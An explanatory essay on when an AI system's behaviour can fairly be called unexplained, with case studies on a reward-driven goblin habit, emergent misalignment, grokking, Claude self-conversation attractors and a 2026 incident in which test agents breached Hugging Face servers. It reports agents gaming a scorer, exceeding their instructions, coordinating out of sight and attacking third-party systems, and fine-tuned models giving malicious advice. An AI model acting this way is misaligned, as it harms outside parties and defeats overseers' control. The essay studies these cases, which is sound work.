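# When it is legitimate to call an AI system's behaviour unexplained or mysterious

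## What "we do not know why" can mean

Developers, researchers and critics of artificial intelligence often say that nobody knows why an AI system does what it does. The statement has a basis in how engineers make these systems, but it is ambiguous. It can mean that nobody has looked for the cause or that no human could ever understand it, and evidence for the first claim does not support the second. Telling such claims apart requires some background on what a trained system is and what would count as explaining it.

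### Known numbers, unknown method

Most of these systems, including the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are artificial neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. In a language model, the input is a set of numbers that encode a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The smallest working part, a unit or "neuron", multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant, and typically turns a negative total into zero. With inputs of 3 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −2 and a constant of 1, the total is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, which is the unit's *activation* for this input. A large language model has billions of weights, which stay the same from one request to the next while the activations change with every input.

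Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Engineers choose the layout of the layers, the training text and an objective, set the weights at random and start an automatic procedure called gradient descent. For a language model, the procedure takes a passage, compares the network's prediction with the actual next token, and expresses the error as one number, L. It then computes how L would change if each weight w changed slightly, and replaces w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. This moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After a huge number of repetitions the network predicts text well, and further training, for example with human ratings of its answers, turns it into an assistant. No one writes the weights by hand or enters a rule for translating a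 sentence or declining a request.

Researchers typically cannot say how a network does its task, even though anyone who holds the weights can read every number, compute the output for any input, repeat a run exactly, and change a number partway through to see what follows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, liken this to the position of a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Part of the difficulty is that one neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer, as Barez and colleagues report, so a list of what each neuron responds to does not show how the network does its task.

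The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a machine that processes information: the task it performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation. Separating them helps identify which part of an explanation is missing. A cash register's task is addition (the total must not depend on the order of the goods). Its algorithm might be to add the last digits first and carry. Its implementation might be cogs or transistors, and the same algorithm could run on either. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply these levels to AI and argue that people understand the training objective well because people wrote it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say much the same of the implementation, which for a network comes down to multiplying arrays of numbers on a chip. The missing part is the algorithm, meaning the representations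 and steps that training has produced.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats it as trivial to say that people know the algorithm because it is simply the whole calculation from input to output. Someone could recite every multiplication in order without learning whether the network adds two numbers by carrying digits or by recalling the sum. There can also be doubt at the top level, about which task the network is performing on a given request. Engineers know the objective they set, but the network may have learned something that merely scored well on it.

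### Why this rather than that

An explanation here means an answer to a why-question, and why-questions usually imply an unstated alternative. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, uses the question of why Elizabeth opened the door. The asker may want to know why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why she opened it rather than letting Michael do it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to the first question, but not to the question of why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. The alternative is called the *contrast*, and we cannot judge an answer without knowing which contrast the asker has in mind.

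Suppose a company's chat model declines to tell a cook how to sharpen a kitchen knife. We could ask why it refused rather than answered, why it refused the cook but helped a carpenter sharpen a chisel, or why it refuses today when it answered last week. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) separates questions that compare an output with a hypothetical alternative from questions about two outputs that both occurred. The question about the knife and the chisel is of the second kind. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose work the 2017 survey draws on, a sensible contrast needs two cases with largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. The knife and the chisel are a promising pair because almost everything except one word is the same.

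Lipton also argued that a why-question with no contrast is a request for every cause of the event, which nobody can provide even for a bouncing ball. Some philosophers do think such questions make sense, as requests for an unbroken causal chain. So some of the mystery can come from how the question is worded. If only a complete causal history counts as an explanation, nobody can explain why a model wrote what it wrote.

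Even with the contrast fixed, there are two ways to explain the behaviour. An *explanation by training history* identifies the data, rewards or training steps that produced it. For example, the people who rated the model's answers may have marked down any that mentioned a knife. An *explanation by mechanism* describes the computation inside the trained network. For example, the word "knife" may increase activity that represents weapons, which makes an apology the most likely next output. Mechanism has its ordinary scientific meaning here, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives as organised causal interactions among parts. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the research that looks for such mechanisms inside networks. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most of this research describes what a finished model computes and leaves out why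 the model came to compute it.

People can explain a model's behaviour by its training without knowing how the network produces it. When GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and only 17% of the time when it was 29. Ku and colleagues say this is presumably because the number 30 is more common in the text on which such models train. That is a decent answer to why the model does better on 30 than on 29, and the experimenters who ran the test had predicted the general pattern from the training objective alone. But this explanation does not describe the steps by which the network counts.

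Refusal is an example of the opposite case. Researchers have found a pattern of activations, or a direction in the space of possible activations, that they can use to push a model towards or away from refusing. This finding reveals some of the mechanism, but not which training examples produced it. There may also be more to the mechanism, as Barez and colleagues warn that a model might represent refusal in other ways that nobody has yet identified.

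### Five readings

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three obstacles to understanding AI systems. First, companies and states keep their systems secret. Second, most people lack the technical skill to read code or mathematics. Third, machine learning works at a scale and complexity that do not fit the way humans reason, so even a skilled reader with full access may not understand it. She separated these obstacles for a practical reason. A reader needs both access to the code and the skill to follow it, so neither disclosure nor training in programming is enough alone.

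Burrell's list concerns what stands between a person and a system. "We do not know why" also reports how far an inquiry has got, or could ever get, and that takes a different list. A question about an AI system's behaviour can be

- *uninvestigated*: nobody has seriously looked for the cause;
- *withheld*: someone keeps back the model, data or records that a study of the cause would need;
- *open*: people with suitable access have investigated and do not yet have the answer;
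- *intractable*: the answer would take infeasible computation, or has no form short enough for a person to grasp;
- *closed*: human minds could never grasp the answer, whatever their time and tools.

Secrecy, in Burrell's sense, leads to questions whose answers are withheld, and scale may lead to questions that are open or intractable. Her category of missing skill has no counterpart among these kinds of question, because someone knows the answer but the listener cannot follow it.

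Suppose a spokesperson for the company whose model refused a request about knives says "we do not know why it refused". This may mean that nobody there has tried to find out. A record of what the staff did, or the absence of one, would be evidence for this. Some checks would take an afternoon, such as resending the request with small changes of wording, finding out whether a separate filter blocked the message before the model received it, and searching the training examples of refusals for kitchen tools. If the staff did none of this, the spokesperson's statement is true but doesn't indicate how hard the refusal is to explain.

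Biderman and colleagues think this kind of neglect is common. They write that when a model misbehaves, developers ask how more training could remove the behaviour, not why it arose. One of their examples is DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO". By their account, OpenAI's fix was to secretly add words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. A company could get rid of the knife refusal in much the same way without learning why it happened.

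An outside researcher who wants to investigate further faces a different problem, which is access. For many leading systems she can only send requests and read replies because, as Ku and colleagues note, the weights and training data are not available outside the companies. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats access, released code and documentation as separate from mechanism, and observes that nobody can interpret a model they cannot reach, however simple it may be. To show that the cause of the refusal is withheld, the researcher should name the missing item, say who holds it, and give a reason to think that it bears on the question. The label "withheld" is relative to a person, since the company's own staff may have the answer on file.

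The question counts as open only if somebody with the weights and the relevant records has tried to answer it using methods that could plausibly have worked. The evidence is an account of the attempts and what they ruled out. Suppose the company's researchers find the refusal direction, push the activations the other way, and get sharpening instructions. They have learned something about how the model refuses, but they may still not know why "knife" triggers a refusal and "chisel" does not. That remaining question is open as of a particular date and relative to a particular set of tools. Barez and colleagues concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete and that the methods scale poorly to large models and long outputs, but they call these limits open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. That is a judgement about where the field is heading, and a run of failed attempts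 would not refute it.

A run of failures would not show that the question is intractable either. To show that, the company needs a positive result, such as a proof that any procedure for finding the answer would take more computation than anyone could carry out. It could also use measurements in which every account short enough to read gets the behaviour badly wrong, but these are weaker because they cover only the accounts that somebody tried. The idea behind the measurements comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who tie understanding to compression. A person understands a series of observations when she has something more concise from which she could reproduce them or predict new ones, which is impossible for pure noise. If the refusal came from a million small influences with no pattern among them, the only faithful account might be the full list. The size of the network doesn't establish that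 this is the case, since a model with billions of weights may refuse for a reason that fits in one sentence.

The claim that the answer is closed is about people as well as the network. Philosophers use *cognitive closure* to mean that a kind of mind cannot form the concepts a given explanation needs. The company would have to show that the refusal depends on such a concept, and that no teaching, instrument or length of study could enable a human to form it. Tests on the model alone could not establish that. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may use concepts for which humans lack the vocabulary, but people regularly acquire new vocabulary, so lacking a word does not mean being unable to learn one.

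Several readings can hold at once. The company may withhold the information outsiders would need to find the cause of the refusal, while its own staff have not investigated it. If the company published the weights but kept the training data private, the mechanism could be an open question for everyone while the training history remained withheld. A question that nobody has investigated may turn out to be intractable or easy, and there is little basis for saying which before anyone looks. However, the same people cannot have both left a question uninvestigated and worked on it without success.

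The combinations make it easy to slide unknowingly from a weak reading to a strong one. The spokesperson says "we do not know why", a newspaper prints that nobody can say why, and a columnist concludes that the machine is beyond human understanding, though no one has learned anything new along the way. Honest general statements can be misread in the same way. When Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says that developers do not understand their own models, he is on the face of it reporting an open question, but a listener can easily hear a closed one. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) says that what training produces is still "a bit of a mystery to engineers", which could mean that the question is open, intractable or closed.

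In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a post on a personal blog, Henry (2026) describes a speaker at a university event who asked the audience which groups of experts fully understand how modern AI systems work. The speaker later answered that AIs are black boxes and no one fully understands them. Henry objects that this confuses the claim that nobody can look inside with the claim that nobody has finished making sense of what is there. He accepts the second claim, but the first holds only for people without the weights, so it reflects withheld access rather than an open question. He adds that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does, but he does not think this makes the worm a black box.

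## Not yet explained: strange behaviours that were investigated

To show that a question about an AI system is open, people need to describe how they tried to answer it, including which causes they tested and which they ruled out. They should also describe the behaviour precisely enough for someone else to look for it, state the contrast that needs explaining, and say what result would settle the question.

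The company whose model refused to discuss a kitchen knife could meet this standard in a few sentences. It could say that the model declines to explain how to sharpen a knife but will explain how to sharpen a chisel, that no separate filter blocked the message, and that the training examples of refusals include no kitchen tools. It could add that its researchers suspect the refusal is caused by the activity that the word "knife" triggers inside the network, and that they could test this by suppressing that activity and resending the request. These statements would give outsiders specific claims to dispute, unlike "we do not know why it refused".

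### The goblins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1, then a new model in ChatGPT, was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this especially alarming. A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more, and the company looked for the cause.

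The first real clue came from comparing groups of users. ChatGPT let people choose a personality for the model, and the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the model had picked up an internet trend.

If 100,000 responses contained 1,000 mentions of goblins, Nerdy would account for 2,500 of the responses and 667 of the mentions, or about 27 mentions per hundred responses. The other 97,500 responses would contain 333 mentions, or about 0.34 per hundred. The rate under Nerdy is therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere. This ratio doesn't depend on the totals chosen, but it assumes that OpenAI counted mentions the same way in both groups.

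That ratio doesn't show that training was the cause. Nerdy worked through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt told the model to be playful and to treat the world as strange, which might lead any model to mention goblins. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI therefore checked its training records. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a task, an automatic scorer assigns each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Staff compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the creature answers in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. An unbiased scorer would give them the higher reward in about half. OpenAI does not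 report the number of datasets or the size of the difference, so the figure is better evidence that there was a bias than of how strong it was.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training under both conditions and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion. (If mentions triple under both conditions, the ratio between them stays at 78 to 1.) OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop in which it reused some of the model's answers as examples in later training, making the model more likely to produce the rewarded word. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

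The training history explains this behaviour well. It even accounts for GPT-5.5, which mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause. But the account lacks a controlled experiment. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but it reports no results from a model trained after all these changes. For GPT-5.5 in its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI relied on an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. This doesn't test the explanation, because the instruction would work equally well if the explanation were wrong.

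OpenAI also does not say why the scorer rated creatures above other playful images, or what change in the weights spread the habit from one prompt to the rest. People have a fair idea why the habit grew rather than staying rare, but they do not know why it was goblins rather than, say, dragons. It is therefore much too broad to say now that "nobody knows why ChatGPT talks about goblins".

Outsiders had little chance of finding the reward, because the decisive evidence was in reward scores that only OpenAI held. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post, compared how several GPT models responded to the Codex prompt and concluded that the results counted against a side effect of training on feedback. The test was reasonable, but a reply then linked to OpenAI's account, which gave exactly that side effect as the cause. Researchers elsewhere can at least study how such a habit spreads. *The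 Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how trained habits carry over between contexts, includes a goblin dataset. The researchers made it by telling a small open model to be a nerdy mentor who always mentions a goblin, collecting its answers to 10,000 ordinary requests, and keeping the answers that followed the instruction.

### Bad code and bad characters

The goblin inquiry worked back from a behaviour to the training, whereas *emergent misalignment* was a surprising result of training that researchers had chosen themselves. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how the resulting model gave malicious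 replies to questions that had nothing to do with code.

Betley's experiment included controls. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise after training on secure code, or after training on insecure code that the examples framed as educational. The first result suggests that further training on code is not enough to cause the problem. The second is more informative because the code was still flawed, so the effect apparently depended on the assistant giving someone flawed code without a legitimate reason. This narrows the question to why a model that learns to do one kind of harm starts to recommend others, rather than just writing bad code.

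Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested several possible explanations and found that the effect isn't specific to code. They generated bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on any of these sets caused broad misalignment, while training on correct advice did not. A GPT-4o model trained only on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice.

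The fine-tuning might also have undone the model's safety training, so the researchers repeated the work on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It became misaligned to a similar degree. They also considered whether the bad examples, which were written by a model asked to be wrong, had passed on that model's attitude. To check, they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The training supplied no bad examples to copy, only a reward for incorrect answers, and broad misalignment still appeared. The reward is a single number per answer, which carries little information, so the researchers inferred that general malice is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

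Wang and colleagues then looked for that representation. Single neurons are a poor guide to what a network represents, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activations as a combination of many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers call a pattern a *feature* when it stands for something, such as a topic or a tone. From 2.1 million candidate patterns in GPT-4o, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen notably after the bad fine-tuning and tested each by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the pattern to the model's activations as it runs.

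Of the ten features that stood out, the most effective was one that the researchers labelled a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. These steering experiments matter more than the label, because a feature could become more active only as a side effect of misalignment, and changing such a feature should do little. There was similar evidence in the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, where some of the retrained o3-mini models wrote of taking on a "bad boy persona". The misalignment was also surprisingly easy to remove, as 200 harmless examples were enough after the insecure-code training.

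On this account, the model learned about many kinds of character from its original training text, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on harmful answers apparently made a bad character more active because this was easier than teaching the model 6,000 separate facts about flawed code. Making that character more active raises the probability of all the harmful answers at once, and of much other behaviour.

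Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) filled some of the gaps in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found similar features in four models whose weights are public. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for text linked to these features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This connects the mechanism to a possible origin in the training data. A stronger test would be to train a model without such stories and see whether the effect weakens.

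Another doubt was that researchers who find the persona in an already misaligned model may have found a result of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona, as a small set of directions in the model's activations, before any harmful fine-tuning. It then compares the effect of these directions with that of an equal number of random ones, because a strong enough push in any direction might disturb a model.

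*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers an alternative to the persona account. Harmful fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep different characters distinct and stable, as well as shifting the assistant towards a bad character. To test this, the paper proposes repeating the harmful fine-tuning with an added objective that preserves how the original model answers questionnaires in the role of various characters. If the assistant still turned harmful while the other characters stayed intact, the shift could happen without this damage. This is a nearly ideal way to admit ignorance, because the paper presents two explanations and an experiment that could distinguish them.

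### Grokking

Researchers have fully explained some of these puzzles, at least for small networks. A network trained on part of a table of sums soon gets all of those sums right but fails on the ones it has not seen, so it has evidently memorised the answers. If training continues long past this point, the network suddenly starts getting the unseen sums right too. This is called *grokking*, which *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces to Power and colleagues in 2022. It was puzzling because nothing in the training changes when the network improves, and the network already had a perfect score on its training examples.

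The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 makes 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the method that small transformers (the type of network behind most chatbots) had learned for this task. The networks represent numbers as angles and add them by rotating around a circle.

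In outline, a number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the 113 hours wind around the circle. The network holds the cosine and sine of the angles for a and b, and combines them with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. The network can then give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, the answer next to the correct one scores 0.998. Adding the scores for a second frequency, k = 40, widens the gap. The same wrong answer scores −0.61 at that frequency, so the totals are 2 for the right answer and 0.39 for its neighbour. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight such frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular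 Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing components of the calculation, sorted by frequency, and measuring the effect on the network's performance. Knowing the method also let them track how it formed during training. The network first memorised the examples, then built the trigonometric circuit (a *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable piece of computation), and finally discarded the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the general method is in place before the test score jumps, but the memorised answers interfere with its output until the network discards them. Part of the puzzle therefore came from assuming that the network changed as suddenly as its test score, when it was changing gradually.

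Later work added a reason why training might favour this solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites a proof that the trigonometric solution maximises the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. It also cites work that connects large margins to grokking. The same paper notes that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms for the same addition task, so an explanation of one network may not apply to a similar one. But it does apply to some quite different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images.

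Multiplication took longer to explain than addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) described an exact analysis of operations other than addition as challenging. When researchers broke the multiplication networks down into frequencies, they found a dense mixture of all frequencies instead of a handful, so the networks seemed to use a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* argues that the mixture came from the analysis, which used frequencies suited to addition when a different set suits multiplication.

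The networks multiply as a slide rule does, by adding exponents. On a clock with 7 hours, every number except 0 is a power of 3, since 3¹ to 3⁶ come to 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 is 5 on this clock. When each number is replaced by its exponent, the handful of frequencies reappears. The method therefore had a short description, despite the dense mixture.

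### Claude in conversation with itself

The fourth case still has no agreed explanation. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests, for Claude Opus 4. Researchers had connected two copies of the model and given them an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then expressed profuse gratitude, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or silence. Across 200 transcripts, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

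Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training for such behaviour. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points. The card describes the behaviour very well. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, it reached the same state within 50 turns about 13% of the time. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual part. The later stages seem to require a conversation that the copies cannot end.

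The card contains much less about the causes. Anthropic showed Claude the transcripts and asked what it made of them, and Claude expressed wonder and curiosity but offered no explanation. In a later interview, *Claude Finds God*, the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish spoke of a lot of uncertainty about the causes, and Fish said they had rather hoped that somebody else would work it out after publication.

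The best-known proposal came from the blogger Scott Alexander in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. He suggested a feedback loop in which each copy slightly amplifies the other's tendencies. A tendency that grew by 10% each turn would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns. Bowman thought this was about right, and supposed that fine-tuning had for some reason taught the models to steer conversations in a warm, curious direction.

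The loop explains reasonably well why the conversations end somewhere extreme rather than staying ordinary, which did not surprise Fish. He was surprised that nearly every conversation went to the same extreme, and the loop does not explain why it should be this one. It also does not obviously explain the ending. The interviewer Clara Collier pointed out that a self-reinforcing process should become more and more manic, whereas these conversations wind down into calm and silence.

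Later studies have made the feedback idea more plausible in general. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate controversial topics for 20 turns. The conversations started out alike but drifted into patterns typical of each model, even when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. A less formal study, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, found that two copies of GPT-5.2 end up designing frameworks and procedures, even when they start by talking about climbing. Settling into a pattern that depends on the model is therefore common, but Ko and Geiping still describe the spiritual version as "overall poorly understood".

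The reason Claude's rut is spiritual lies in its training or its internals. One possible explanation draws on *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), which found that models from several families claim to have subjective experience when prompts keep them attending to their own processing. Two copies of Claude with no topic have mostly each other to talk about, which may have a similar effect. That would help explain why they turn to consciousness, but not why they express gratitude or fall silent.

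The funny-attractors study provides a different kind of evidence because it used saved versions of one model, OLMo, from different stages of training. After an early stage of training on example answers, copies of OLMo repeated polite phrases to each other word for word. Early in reinforcement learning, they talked about physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four out of five conversations had become pure "zen", with lines about listening and waiting and a leaf emoji. This suggests that reinforcement learning is a source of such language, at least in OLMo. But there were only five conversations per version, and with the released model only two of the five became pure "zen".

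Later Claude models behave differently, which should be a useful clue to the cause. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) covers 200 self-conversations for each of several models. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of those with Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. More than half of the conversations between copies of Mythos Preview ended in a coherent but circular discussion of their inability to stop talking. The card does not say what caused the change. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports that several of six models, each from a different company, reached the spiritual state when talking to copies of themselves. Only one of the six was a Claude model, so the behaviour is not unique to Claude.

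Comparing released versions of Claude cannot answer the question because, as Bowman said, they differ in their original training data, their fine-tuning and the weight given to each part of it. A better test would be to train several copies of one model that differ in a single ingredient, such as the examples meant to give Claude its character, and count how many of their conversations end on spiritual themes. Researchers could also look for features that grow stronger as a conversation turns spiritual, and suppress them to see whether the conversation takes a different direction. Anthropic could run both experiments on Claude, but outsiders cannot run either because they lack the weights and the training data.

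I therefore hesitate to call this question simply open. Researchers have investigated why models in general settle into repetitive patterns, and that question is properly open. The reason Claude Opus 4 settled into this particular pattern is withheld from outsiders, and Anthropic has published careful measurements of the behaviour but no serious attempt to isolate its cause. That may be a sensible use of its staff's time, but it means that the lack of an answer is weak evidence that the answer is hard to find.

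### What moved the questions

OpenAI published a cause for the goblins less than six months after the first count. Researchers found a partial mechanism for emergent misalignment within the year of its discovery and were still arguing about the rest in 2026. They took about a year to recover the method behind grokked addition and about four years to recover the one for multiplication. The spiritual conversations have been on record since May 2025 and still have no agreed cause more than sixteen months later.

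These differences are probably due partly to difficulty and partly to the kind of evidence that people could collect. Staff with access to the reward scores made progress on the goblin question when they compared answers to the same task. Researchers made progress on emergent misalignment by using control datasets and by changing activity inside the network. Those studying grokked multiplication had the networks all along but lacked suitable mathematics. Most of the published evidence on Claude's conversations consists of further descriptions of the behaviour in more models, which show how widespread the pattern is but do little to explain why it occurs.

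The successful investigations don't show that every strange behaviour can currently be explained. Companies and researchers are more likely to write up an investigation that found an explanation than one that didn't, and nobody knows how many found none. The solved cases were also easier to study, because mentions of goblins can be counted, sums can be checked, and anyone with a suitable model can produce emergent misalignment on demand. An odd decision that a system makes once, in circumstances that nobody can recreate, is much harder to investigate.

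## Uninvestigated or withheld: what an incident inquiry could not establish

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models when copies of them broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The copies ran as *agents*, which can use software tools and take many steps without a person's approval. On August 26, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings about the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

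The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 went on to join the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, for "highly persistent internal model". Nearly all the others were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

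### Six days and seven questions

On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the inquiry would cover seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol.

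The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. This method over-represents agents that broke in, so the sample is a poor guide to how many held back. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Some were already in the first set, so the investigators had about 1,300 in total, all with the agents' chains of thought.

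To check for missing agents, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Wijk and colleagues also admit that they had mistaken "PHASEONE" for a stage of some large project, and learned only from the extra data on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

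To read all the transcripts in six days, three people would each have had to read about 72 a day. Many ran to millions of tokens, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which cost around $400,000 in credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

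Wijk and colleagues say that such agents are often unreliable. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had carried out the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. One of the investigators later wrote, in a post reproduced by The Code, that they had no strong reason to expect deliberate sabotage, but they also doubted that they would have noticed it.

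### Why the agents attacked

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, which appeared before the inquiry's results, gave the early explanation that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

The agents already had a way to obtain the right flags without using the specified flaws. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by another route. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped its data would reveal how this check worked. According to the investigators, OpenAI was using no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

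The evidence for this motive comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasons in their chains of thought and could assign several to one agent. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. At least 86 were therefore marked as having both interests, so these counts do not establish which mattered more. When asked for a single main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

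The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also suspected that many agents wanted the records for clues about the scorer, which would strengthen their conclusion. I think they established fairly securely that the agents were interested in the scorer, but the exact ranking of the motives remains open because people who examined the right transcripts could not quite separate them. A chain of thought shows the reason that an agent wrote down. Nobody here investigated the mechanism, that is, whether the computation inside the network followed that reason.

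The faulty tasks explain another part of the behaviour. Contrary to the developers' intention, an estimated 30–40% of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. One agent, for instance, worked out that its program discarded the only output the flaw could affect. An agent given such a task cannot succeed honestly, and the investigators found that these agents searched widely for ways to cheat.

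This is a good explanation of why the agents cheated instead of solving their tasks, but not of why they cheated instead of reporting that the tasks were impossible. The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their instructions, and one gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. A different model might have stopped once it concluded that the task was impossible. These models presumably carried on because of something in their training.

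### Three questions outside the agreement

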